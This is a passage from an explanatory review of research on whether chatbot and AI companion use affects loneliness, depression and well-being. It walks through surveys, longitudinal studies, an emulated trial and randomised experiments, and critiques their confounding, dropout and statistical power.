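Perlis and colleagues did not adjust for loneliness, and they acknowledge that earlier psychiatric diagnoses could also have affected their result. A fairly ordinary difference between people who take up AI and people who don't would be enough to produce that result, though the difference may not be loneliness.

### Why purpose predicts distress better than amount

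The gap is larger when researchers ask about a use of AI closely tied to feeling unwell. According to the University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026), a study of nearly 100,000 young adults found that those who asked AI about health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression. This is expected, since someone who can't sleep and has a racing heart has more reason to ask about health.

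*Beyond Frequency*, a 2026 survey of Chinese university students, examined whether depressive symptoms were related to how often students used AI and what they used it for. Frequency of use was unrelated to symptoms (coefficient −0.016). Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms (−0.089), while those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more (0.039). Using it for help with writing (0.060) or programming (0.057) was linked to more symptoms a little more strongly than companionship was. Perhaps students who are behind with their coursework are both stressed and more likely to turn to AI for help. Accounting for eight purposes raised the explained share of variation in symptoms from 3.8% to 5.9%, so purpose was a better predictor than frequency, but still a weak one.

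Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain*, found a similar pattern among 222 students. How often students used AI overall was unrelated to their mental health, but use for emotional and social needs had a correlation of 0.19 with depression and 0.15 with social anxiety. Practical use was also correlated with social anxiety, at 0.14. Brain scans showed that students who used AI more for emotional needs had less grey matter in areas that help process emotion, including part of the amygdala. The researchers scanned each student only once, so the difference may have existed before the student used a chatbot.

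The link between AI use and mental health may also vary with the purpose of use and the user's gender. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of young adults in which using AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, and using it for learning was associated with less. Use for emotional support was associated with loneliness among young men but not among young women.

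Time spent with a chatbot is a poor guide to emotional use because most AI use is practical. A programmer asking about a database and a man describing his divorce may use a chatbot for the same number of minutes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an early analysis by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that even among heavy users, emotional use was concentrated in a small minority. The researchers used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. They compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, who had ranked among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day, with a random sample of voice users.

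Among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed any given sign rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only about the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The team also surveyed 4,076 users in November 2024, of whom 1,743 were heavy users. Heavy users and the rest gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend or to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. The survey mainly asked how people saw ChatGPT, so it can't show whether heavy users were more depressed. The participants were also volunteers recruited through a pop-up on the website. Voice mode was still fairly new then, and today's users may answer differently.

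### Companionship on Character.AI

Character.AI is a better place than ChatGPT to study companionship because its users talk to invented characters, including romantic partners, mentors and fictional heroes. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and 237 of them also donated chats from 4,664 sessions. Everyone in the study used chatbots, so it compares people who use them for companionship with people who use them for other reasons.

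The researchers identified companionship use in three ways. Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they used most. Of the participants who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

On all three measures, companionship was associated with lower well-being. The researchers scored well-being from questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging. People who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored below other users by about as much as single people scored below those with partners. More intense use in general was associated with higher well-being. But the intensity score combined time spent with attitudes, such as how attached people felt to their chatbots,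 so some of this association may come from cheerful people who rate everything highly.

Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, those most willing to confide in them had the lowest well-being. More intense use was also associated with lower well-being in this group, relative to other users. Both results are based on only about 130 people, and neither was clear when the researchers identified companionship use from participants' descriptions instead, so they need repeating.

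People with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, but the tendency was weak. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used it this way. The link between companionship use and well-being did not detectably differ with network size. The survey therefore found no evidence that companion chatbots make up for a lack of friends, or that they are especially bad for people who have few.

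Zhang and colleagues' published coefficients imply that intense use was associated with higher well-being on average, and more strongly among people with small social networks (about 0.36 for someone one SD below the average network size, and 0.14 for someone one SD above it). They interpret this result as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends, which is also possible. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own coverage of the study, instead links intense use to poor well-being among people with small networks. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, said that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI, but the survey measured loneliness only once, so it cannot show whether people became lonelier.

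A close bond with a chatbot isn't a reliable sign of loneliness. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed answers from 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three quarters of them with general-purpose assistants. They sorted these people into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. People with closer bonds also had stronger practical motives, so surveys lose information when they force people to choose between "practical" and "emotional" use.

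### Does emotional use cause distress, or follow from it?

Using chatbots for emotional support may make people worse off, and Zhang and colleagues suggest one reason is that it displaces contact with other people. A chatbot could also give a poor answer to someone in crisis, or comfort them just enough that they put off seeing a doctor.

Alternatively, people who already feel bad may turn to chatbots for comfort. The chats that Character.AI users donated fit this explanation well. Of the conversations in which users revealed the most about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Some users described mental health problems that went back to childhood trauma, which chatbots could not have caused.

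*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, and that the share was almost half among those in severe distress. Finding more AI use among distressed people doesn't show which came first, because an odds ratio is the same in both directions. In the imaginary town, depressed people have 1.35 times the odds of using AI daily, just as daily users have 1.35 times the odds of being depressed. The reason people gave for using AI is better evidence that the distress came first, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with their mental health probably had a problem already.

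*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, found that those who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Presumably few of them went to the doctor because of a chatbot.

Surveys so far suggest that people who confide in chatbots also seek help from other people. If chatbots were replacing human help, these people might be expected to confide less in others. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for this purpose. Nearly all of these users were also getting help from friends, family or professionals, but about two thirds still wanted more support. In a November 2026 survey of 1,500 young adults, chatbot users had more symptoms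 than non-users but also talked more to friends and family about some problems. Troubled people would behave this way if they were trying every source of help they could find, but they might have talked to friends even more without a chatbot.

Both explanations can be true of the same person. Someone may turn to a chatbot after a bad week, and the evenings they then spend with it may keep them from phoning a friend. To find out which came first, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly. Perlis's group did this in a later study, as did researchers in a 12-month study of Character.AI users.

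## Studies that follow the same people over time

In a longitudinal study, researchers question the same people two or more times, in rounds called waves. If people who use chatbots heavily in March are lonelier in July than their March answers would predict, their chatbot use came before the change. If people who are lonely in March use chatbots more in July, the loneliness came first. Both can be true, and a study with several waves can detect both.

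Chatbot use can come before a rise in loneliness without causing it. For example, a woman whose partner moves out in February might start talking to a chatbot that month and be lonelier by July, when her friends have stopped checking on her. The breakup may have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

The table shows three imaginary people. Three times, a researcher has recorded each person's weekly hours with a chatbot and their score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80.

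| Person | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 hours, score 32 | 3 hours, score 31 | 4 hours, score 30 |
| Ben | 6 hours, score 42 | 7 hours, score 41 | 8 hours, score 40 |
| Chloe | 10 hours, score 52 | 11 hours, score 51 | 12 hours, score 50 |

Chloe uses her chatbot most and is the loneliest, while Ana uses hers least and is the least lonely. But each of them becomes one point less lonely with every extra hour of use. Predicting what would happen if Chloe cut down requires looking at how her own loneliness changes with her use, rather than comparing her with Ana.

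Researchers can isolate changes within people by comparing each answer with that person's own average. This removes the influence of everything that stays the same during the study, such as temperament or a difficult childhood, even if nobody measured it. Things that change, such as a breakup, can still influence the results. An older method, the cross-lagged panel model, predicts people's later loneliness from their earlier loneliness and earlier AI use. It mixes differences between people with changes within them, so researchers can mistake one for the other.

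Separating lasting differences between people from changes within them matters because loneliness is fairly stable. Marttila, Koivula and colleagues (2026) surveyed 753 Finnish adults every six months from 2021 to 2023 for *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*. About 77% of the variation in loneliness came from lasting differences between people, and the rest from changes within them. When people's internet use was more compulsive than usual for them, they were also lonelier than usual, and adjusting for stress and general mental health made little difference. But more compulsive use didn't predict greater loneliness six or twelve months later, and loneliness didn't predict later compulsive use.

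The surveys may have been too far apart to show whether heavy internet use came before loneliness. Marttila and colleagues describe someone who starts using the internet heavily four months after one survey, becomes lonely in the fifth month and is still lonely at the next survey in the sixth. That survey records both changes at once. Studies of chatbots have the same problem, because nobody knows whether any effect on loneliness takes days or years.

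### Social chatbot use and loneliness over a year

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one of the four surveys, 979 completed all of them, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). In each survey, participants said how often in the past four months they had used chatbots socially, such as for company, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so, and average use didn't change noticeably over the year.

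The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated participants had felt from other people, and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated at one wave used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people whose social use increased felt more isolated at the next wave. People who felt less connected also used chatbots more afterwards, but greater use did not significantly predict a fall in connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse, because it appears on both measures.

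The two measures may give different results because they cover different things. A man who spends his evenings with a chatbot may feel cut off from people and still know that his sister would help him in a crisis. Folk and Dunn also describe the broader measure as more stable, and if scores barely move in four months, there is little change for AI use to predict. Any small effect of chatbots on loneliness might therefore show up in answers to the single question but not in the broader measure.

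A less worrying explanation is that the single question is less reliable. A lonely person might happen to give a cheerful answer in March, use chatbots a lot that spring because they are lonely, and answer accurately in July. They would seem to have grown lonelier after using chatbots, although their loneliness hadn't changed. One inaccurate answer affects a broader measure less. The results don't show which explanation is right. The effects on the two measures may not differ in size, even though only one was statistically significant.

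Folk and Dunn asked about some life events that might drive both chatbot use and loneliness: moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people tended to feel less connected after a breakup but didn't use chatbots more. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the link, though a slower change such as worsening depression still could. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, which makes chance findings more likely.

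*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 adults in Japan for six months. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice had lower well-being, partly because they were lonelier. This link through loneliness did not appear in the changes over six months. Using ChatGPT for programming did predict falling well-being, though not through loneliness. The researchers tested at least seven kinds of use, so this one result could be due to chance.

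### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions*, by Zhang and colleagues, follows up with the Character.AI users the same team surveyed for *Nature Human Behaviour*. Of the 1,182 users it covers, 439 answered a second survey about 12 months after the first, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to still do so a year later. At that point, they also used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more, even after adjusting for how much they had done both at the start. This could be because each good conversation made the next one more likely, or because some people have a lasting preference for chatbots.

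Use at the start had no clear direct link to well-being a year later. The researchers did find indirect links, using mediation analysis. This method estimates how much of an association runs through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Here the mediator was chatbot use at the second survey. Someone who was one SD above average in intensity of use at the start was 0.42 SD above average a year later. Someone one SD higher in intensity at the second survey had well-being 0.08 SD lower, after adjustment for their use and well-being at the first. The indirect link is the product of the two:

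0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

The corresponding figure was −0.02 both for companionship use, as judged from people's descriptions of their chatbots, and for willingness to confide. These differences are tiny. A fall of 0.03 standard deviations would move the middle person in a line of 100 by about one place.

The researchers then tested displacement by checking whether less time with people in person explained the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. Greater intensity of use at the second survey was associated with less time with people (−0.17), and more time with people was associated with higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect link of −0.02. According to the abstract, lower in-person contact mainly explained why chatbot use went with lower well-being, but the coefficients don't support "mainly". A link of −0.06 remained after the researchers accounted for in-person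 time, so this time explains less than a third of the total. The remaining link wasn't statistically significant, so it could be zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that it is.

The analysis also can't show that chatbots replaced time with people, because all three measures in this chain come from the second survey. The same answers could come from a user who talked to chatbots more, saw friends less and became unhappy as a result, from someone who became depressed, stopped going out and filled the evenings with a chatbot, or from someone who lost a sociable job. The first survey didn't measure time with people, so the researchers can't check whether it had fallen or had always been low.

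The researchers tried to address the timing problem by simulating people's chatbot use between the surveys as a weighted average of their first and second answers. The association with lower well-being persisted, but it weakened as the first answers were given more weight. This may be because recent use matters most, but the same weakening would appear if feeling bad at the time of the second survey led people to use chatbots more. Averaging the two answers also can't establish what people actually did in the months between surveys.

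Almost 63% of the original participants didn't take the second survey, largely because many had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who did take it had started with lower well-being and less intense use. The researchers estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted for it, but this can't correct for reasons they didn't measure. Dropout also makes the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure includes 743 people who never came back.

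A third survey would have let the researchers measure chatbot use first, time with people next and well-being last. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, used this order with anxiety about social interaction as the mediator, surveying 1,200 Chinese students three times about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were later more anxious (0.16), and more anxious students were later lonelier (0.23), an indirect link of about 0.04 towards more loneliness. But feeling supported by chatbots at the second survey also directly predicted less loneliness at the third (−0.17). This direct link appeared among students who had strong support from people at the start, but not clearly among those with little.

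If these results are right, chatbots could make students more nervous around people and still leave them less lonely overall. However, Hu used a cross-lagged model, so lasting differences between students may explain some of the links. A model meant to separate out those differences failed to produce a usable solution. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Average depression scores were almost identical at the second and third waves (12.39 and 12.45, with a similar spread), yet the reported share of students scoring 10 or more rose from 55% to 73%.

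Taking measurements in sequence does not rule out confounding. In their deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to give up AI for two weeks, so any resulting change in time spent with people can be attributed to giving up AI. The link between that time and loneliness could still be confounded.

### A trial imitated with survey data

Researchers who can't run a randomised trial can use target trial emulation, which means writing down the trial they would like to run and copying it as closely as their data allow. *How work hours affect well-being*, which applies the method to a large panel survey, sets out the decisions involved: who can take part, when follow-up starts, what each group does, how people are assigned to groups, and which outcomes to compare. Making these decisions explicit prevents some common errors, such as adjusting for something that happened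 after the imaginary treatment began.

*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used three waves of an American survey, from June 2024 to January 2025, to emulate a trial that assigned some adults to use generative AI several times a week or more and others to use it less. Participants had chosen for themselves how often to use it, and 2,862 of the 19,099 people in the first survey (15%) were frequent users. The outcome was depression at follow-up, measured with the PHQ-9 questionnaire.

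Random assignment is the hardest part to imitate. Researchers commonly imitate it with weights, which make some people count for more than others. Suppose that 40% of frequent users but only 20% of everyone else were depressed at the start. Counting each depressed frequent user as half a person, and each of the other frequent users as one and a third, lowers the depressed share of frequent users to 20%, the same as for everyone else. Weights can balance many characteristics at once, but only those the survey measured. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy*, a review that covers the method, warns that weighting cannot fix missing data, inaccurate measurement, unmeasured confounding or an unrepresentative sample.

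In the weighted comparison, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower for depression at follow-up than everyone else, which is no detectable difference (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher). Based on the standard deviation (SD) of 6.7 points in the group's later survey, that interval is equivalent to a range from 0.14 SD fewer symptoms to 0.09 SD more. If the method's assumptions hold, an average harm much larger than 0.09 SD is unlikely. A harm of 0.09 SD would still be about as large as the gain in well-being that people got from four weeks without Facebook.

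Perlis and colleagues also used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to look for groups in which AI had a larger or smaller effect, and found no clear sign of such groups.

### Why the group's earlier survey found a link

In the same group's survey, daily AI users scored roughly one point higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used AI. The emulated trial was published four months after the survey, but it isn't an update of that finding because its data end in January 2025, before the survey began in April.

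The two studies also compared different groups. The survey compared daily users with people who never used AI, while the trial compared people who used it at least several times a week with everyone who used it less, including weekly users, so a real effect of daily use would look smaller in the trial. The estimates are also closer than they seem, because their intervals overlap. The trial's interval extends up to 0.59 points, and the survey's intervals for its two groups of daily users begin at 0.55 and 0.35 points.

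Confounding is still the most plausible explanation for much of the gap. Perlis and colleagues suggest that confounding may have produced the earlier findings, as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. If people with long-standing troubles use AI more, a single survey will show more depression among heavier users, but those users won't necessarily get worse over the next few months.

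However, the same pattern would appear if AI had already harmed frequent users before the first survey and then stopped making them worse. The trial sorted people by how often they used AI when it began, so many frequent users had probably been using it for some time. Adjusting for their depression at that point would hide any harm already done. A better imitation would start with people who didn't use AI and compare those who later started with those who didn't.

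Dropout could also hide harm, since only 3,109 people, or 16.3%, returned for follow-up. If frequent use made one person in ten worse by ten points and didn't affect the rest, the average harm would be one point. But the study would find no harm if everyone who got worse stopped answering surveys. This would require frequent users who got worse to be more likely to drop out than other people who got worse, and nobody knows whether they were. Dropout also made the estimate less precise, since only about 470 frequent users remained if they returned at the same rate as everyone else.

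The trial also covered less than seven months, which is too short to detect a slow process such as losing touch with friends and becoming depressed a year or two later. Folk and Dunn found changes in emotional isolation within four months, but any resulting depression may take longer to appear.

Another possibility is that few frequent users were confiding in AI. If a fifth of them did so, and it raised their depression scores by two points without affecting anyone else, the average for frequent users would rise by 0.4 points, which is within the trial's interval. If a third did, as in the study that Gawel describes, the average would rise by 0.67 points, just outside the interval. The trial is therefore evidence against a harm of this size only if emotional use was already common in 2024. The search for vulnerable groups could have missed people who confided in AI, because a causal forest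 can find only groups that the survey's questions can distinguish.

The trial's result is also compatible with Folk and Dunn's, because the trial tested whether frequent AI use of any kind worsens depression, while Folk and Dunn examined whether social use worsens loneliness. Chatbots could make some people who use them for company feel more isolated without measurably raising depression among AI users as a whole.

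## Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot

Random assignment addresses the confounding that studies following people over time can't rule out, but chatbot trials have so far lasted only a few weeks, with a few minutes of use a day. Their results range from a clear reduction in loneliness to no effect, depending largely on when researchers measured loneliness and what the comparison group did.

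### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a single conversation with a chatbot reduces loneliness. In April 2023 the researchers recruited 601 adults online and assigned each of them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways: chatting with a companion chatbot, chatting with the same chatbot while believing it was a person, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Participants answered three questions from the UCLA loneliness scale before and after, and the researchers scored their answers out of 100.

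| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. It lowered loneliness by 11.7 points compared with doing nothing, partly because sitting alone with their thoughts made people lonelier. It lowered loneliness by 3.7 points compared with YouTube and made almost no difference compared with a stranger.

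De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot worked about as well as a person and better than YouTube, but the groups being compared were too small to establish either claim. The paper's test statistics imply a margin of error of about 4.7 points for the comparison with YouTube, so the true difference could be zero. For the comparison with a person, the margin is about 6.6 points, nearly as large as the chatbot's effect.

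Assignment to the groups also wasn't fully random. People due to chat with a person got the disguised chatbot instead if no partner turned up within a minute. The researchers counted only the 37% of the disguised-chatbot group who believed the deception. They also excluded about half of all participants for failing questions about the survey itself, although the results were similar when they included people who had failed the most troublesome question.

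### Feeling heard

In May 2024 the team examined why the conversation helped. They assigned 1,381 people to spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4 but with different instructions. A caring companion called Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, or 0.30 standard deviations. A formal assistant with no emotional responses lowered it by 2.1 points. A bot that could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and help with grammar made no detectable difference.

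Participants also rated how much they felt heard, for example whether the chatbot seemed to see things from their point of view. The averages were 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited bot. Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than the chatbot's perceived competence did. But people gave these ratings in the same survey as their final loneliness scores, so those who felt better may have rated the chatbot more generously. The formal assistant was also colder than ChatGPT usually is, so an ordinary assistant might do better in a friendly chat.

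People might report a fall in loneliness because an earlier question has made them think about it. To check this, the team asked another 713 people about loneliness only after their chat. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had used the limited bot, a gap of 0.40 SD. Some of that gap could reflect irritation at spending 15 minutes with a program that turns down most requests. According to the abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026), distraction and talking about oneself do not explain the benefit on their own.

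Other experiments also suggest that, in a single exchange, how a partner behaves matters more than whether it is a human or a chatbot. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a human or a chatbot. The partner's supportiveness affected how people felt afterwards, but their belief about whether it was human did not.

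The psychologist Nicholas Epley is more sceptical. He told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel known by another person, and so creates no meaningful connection. This is compatible with De Freitas's results, because someone can feel better after a chat without forming a relationship. If Epley is right, though, the relief should fade between conversations.

### Relief that did not build up over a week

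In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues asked one group to talk to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week and another group only to report their loneliness each day. Among the 314 people who completed all seven chats, loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a session and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 SD. It fell after every daily session, most on the first day.

There is little sign that the relief lasted from one session to the next. If it had, the chatbot users should have begun each session less lonely than the 362 people who only answered questions. The users' average score before a session was 36.6 over the week, while the comparison group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, at least as fast in the comparison group as among the chatbot users. The researchers suggest that people may have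 found the daily check-ins caring. In the 2024 abstract, they wrote that the companion reduced loneliness "over the course of a week", whereas in the published one they describe "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), probably because their daily sessions took about 20 minutes, while the comparison group's took under two. Analyses that included the dropouts, or matched the groups on demographics, gave similar results. The uneven dropout is also less likely to have distorted the before-and-after falls, because they compare the same people minutes apart.

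### A fellow student, a chatbot or a journal

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether daily conversations have a lasting effect on loneliness. They recruited 296 students in their first term at a Canadian university, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. The researchers assigned each student to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. They measured loneliness before the trial and on day 15, rather than right after a chat.

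Loneliness fell by about 9% among students paired with a peer and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journaling groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For someone who started at 40 on the full UCLA loneliness scale, that would be a drop of 3.6 points with a peer and 0.8 points in the other groups. Metko's summary of the trial notes that negative mood fell among students who used the chatbot, Sam, and among those paired with a peer, compared with those who journaled.

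A lack of warmth doesn't explain why Sam failed to reduce loneliness. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers had instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and show care, and that their analysis found that Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. The students, however, expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards one another. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the study's lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. The trial didn't test this, since it didn't randomly assign students to give more or less support.

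A simpler explanation is that the peers, unlike Sam, could become real friends. They had met briefly in person before texting, they lived around the same campus, and a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. The trial therefore compares a chatbot with a potential friend, rather than with human conversation alone.

Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, said that students also have many chances to meet people, and that companion chatbots could be more useful to isolated people, such as some older adults. The researchers stressed that they found no evidence that chatbots made anyone lonelier.

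### Three weeks of Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent screenshots as proof and earned bonuses for continuing. The 155 who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, so poor compliance can't explain the results.

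The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, in a broader measure of social health or in how people thought their daily task had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than the game players did (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but by day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Chatting may have made Replika users want company more, or the puzzle may have distracted the game players from wanting it.

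Guingrich and Graziano then looked within the Replika group. People who began with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, for instance by attributing feelings or consciousness to it. Those who saw it as more human-like said it had affected their social lives more (correlation of 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a possible cause for concern, but the people who saw Replika as most human-like mostly reported better effects on their relationships, and their scores on the social health questionnaire were no different.

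This link is also only a correlation, because the researchers assigned people to use Replika but not to see it as human-like. A similar, weaker correlation (0.33) appeared among people who played word games. Some participants may give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about, including how human-like a word game is and how much it affects their friendships.

### Choosing what to compare a chatbot with

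The choice of comparison activity affects the result. Doing nothing can make people lonelier, which makes the chatbot look better. Journaling controls for the effect of reflecting on one's day, but it may also help, so a chatbot that only matches it could still be better than nothing. Word games control for screen time but can distract people from wanting company. A human conversation partner is a much higher standard, especially one who might become a friend.

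The choice of comparison activity can even make a benefit look like a harm. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, had 52 students in Singapore spend five days talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five days journaling, in random order. Their self-esteem was higher after journaling, which the researchers describe as a trade-off of AI conversation. But the researchers didn't measure self-esteem at the start, so journaling may have raised it while ChatGPT left it unchanged, or both may have raised it by different amounts. Self-esteem was also one of about ten exploratory measures, so the difference could be due to chance.

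The most useful comparison is between using a chatbot and what the person would otherwise have done. De Freitas's results suggest that a chatbot could help a widower for a while if he would otherwise lie awake in the middle of the night. But the trial by Li and colleagues suggests that a new student who might otherwise knock on a neighbour's door would benefit more from doing that than from using a chatbot.

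### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials of everyday chatbot use. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. To test whether the kind of use mattered, the team randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject they liked.

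Combining the three modes with the three types of conversation gives nine groups of about 109 people. To compare voice with text, researchers can pool everyone who used the same mode, whatever they talked about, which gives about 327 people per mode. The team measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, according to the abstract of its latest version. The team had revised its analysis since the first version, from March 2025, whose abstract reported that voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although this advantage shrank with heavy use, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness.

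Small differences between groups are fragile in a trial with so many comparisons. Comparing two of the modes with the third, and two of the conversation types with the third, makes four comparisons for each outcome, or 16 for all four. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

Both versions also include the finding that people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The trial didn't randomise the amount of use, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum. Someone having a lonely month may have talked to it for longer.

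In a trial of heart drugs reported in 1980, about 15% of the men who reliably took their placebo pills died within five years, compared with 28% of those who often skipped them. The pills contained no drug, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Heavy chatbot users may also differ from light users in other ways, so to find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

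Press coverage often blurred the difference between assigned and chosen use. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, an article about the first version and a companion study, reported that using ChatGPT was associated with reduced loneliness but also less socialising. In 2026, after the revision, 404 Media still quoted the original abstract, including its link between heavier use and greater loneliness. Readers of this coverage might conclude either that ChatGPT relieves loneliness or that it causes it.

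The trial can't establish either, because every participant used ChatGPT. Average loneliness could have fallen over the four weeks because of the season or because people were taking part in a study. Taking part may also have reduced loneliness among De Freitas's participants who only answered questions.

### What a null result can rule out

Finding no significant effect is different from showing that there is none. When two groups have *n₁* and *n₂* members, the margin of error for the difference between their averages, in SDs, is roughly

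1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

Guingrich and Graziano's study compared 78 Replika users with 77 game players, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.31 standard deviations (SD). Even if both groups had finished with the same average loneliness, Replika could have raised or lowered loneliness by up to 0.31 SD, or about three points on the UCLA scale.

| Trial | Comparison | People per group | Approximate margin of error |
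|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | 78 and 77 | ±0.31 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot and journaling | About 99 | ±0.28 SD |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice and text | About 327 | ±0.15 SD |

Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start can reduce these margins by perhaps a third. The trials could then detect an effect as large as the half-SD gain from blocking mobile internet on phones, but would probably miss one as small as the 0.09 SD gain from leaving Facebook. Without adjustment, a trial would need about 770 people in each group to get the margin down to 0.10 SD.

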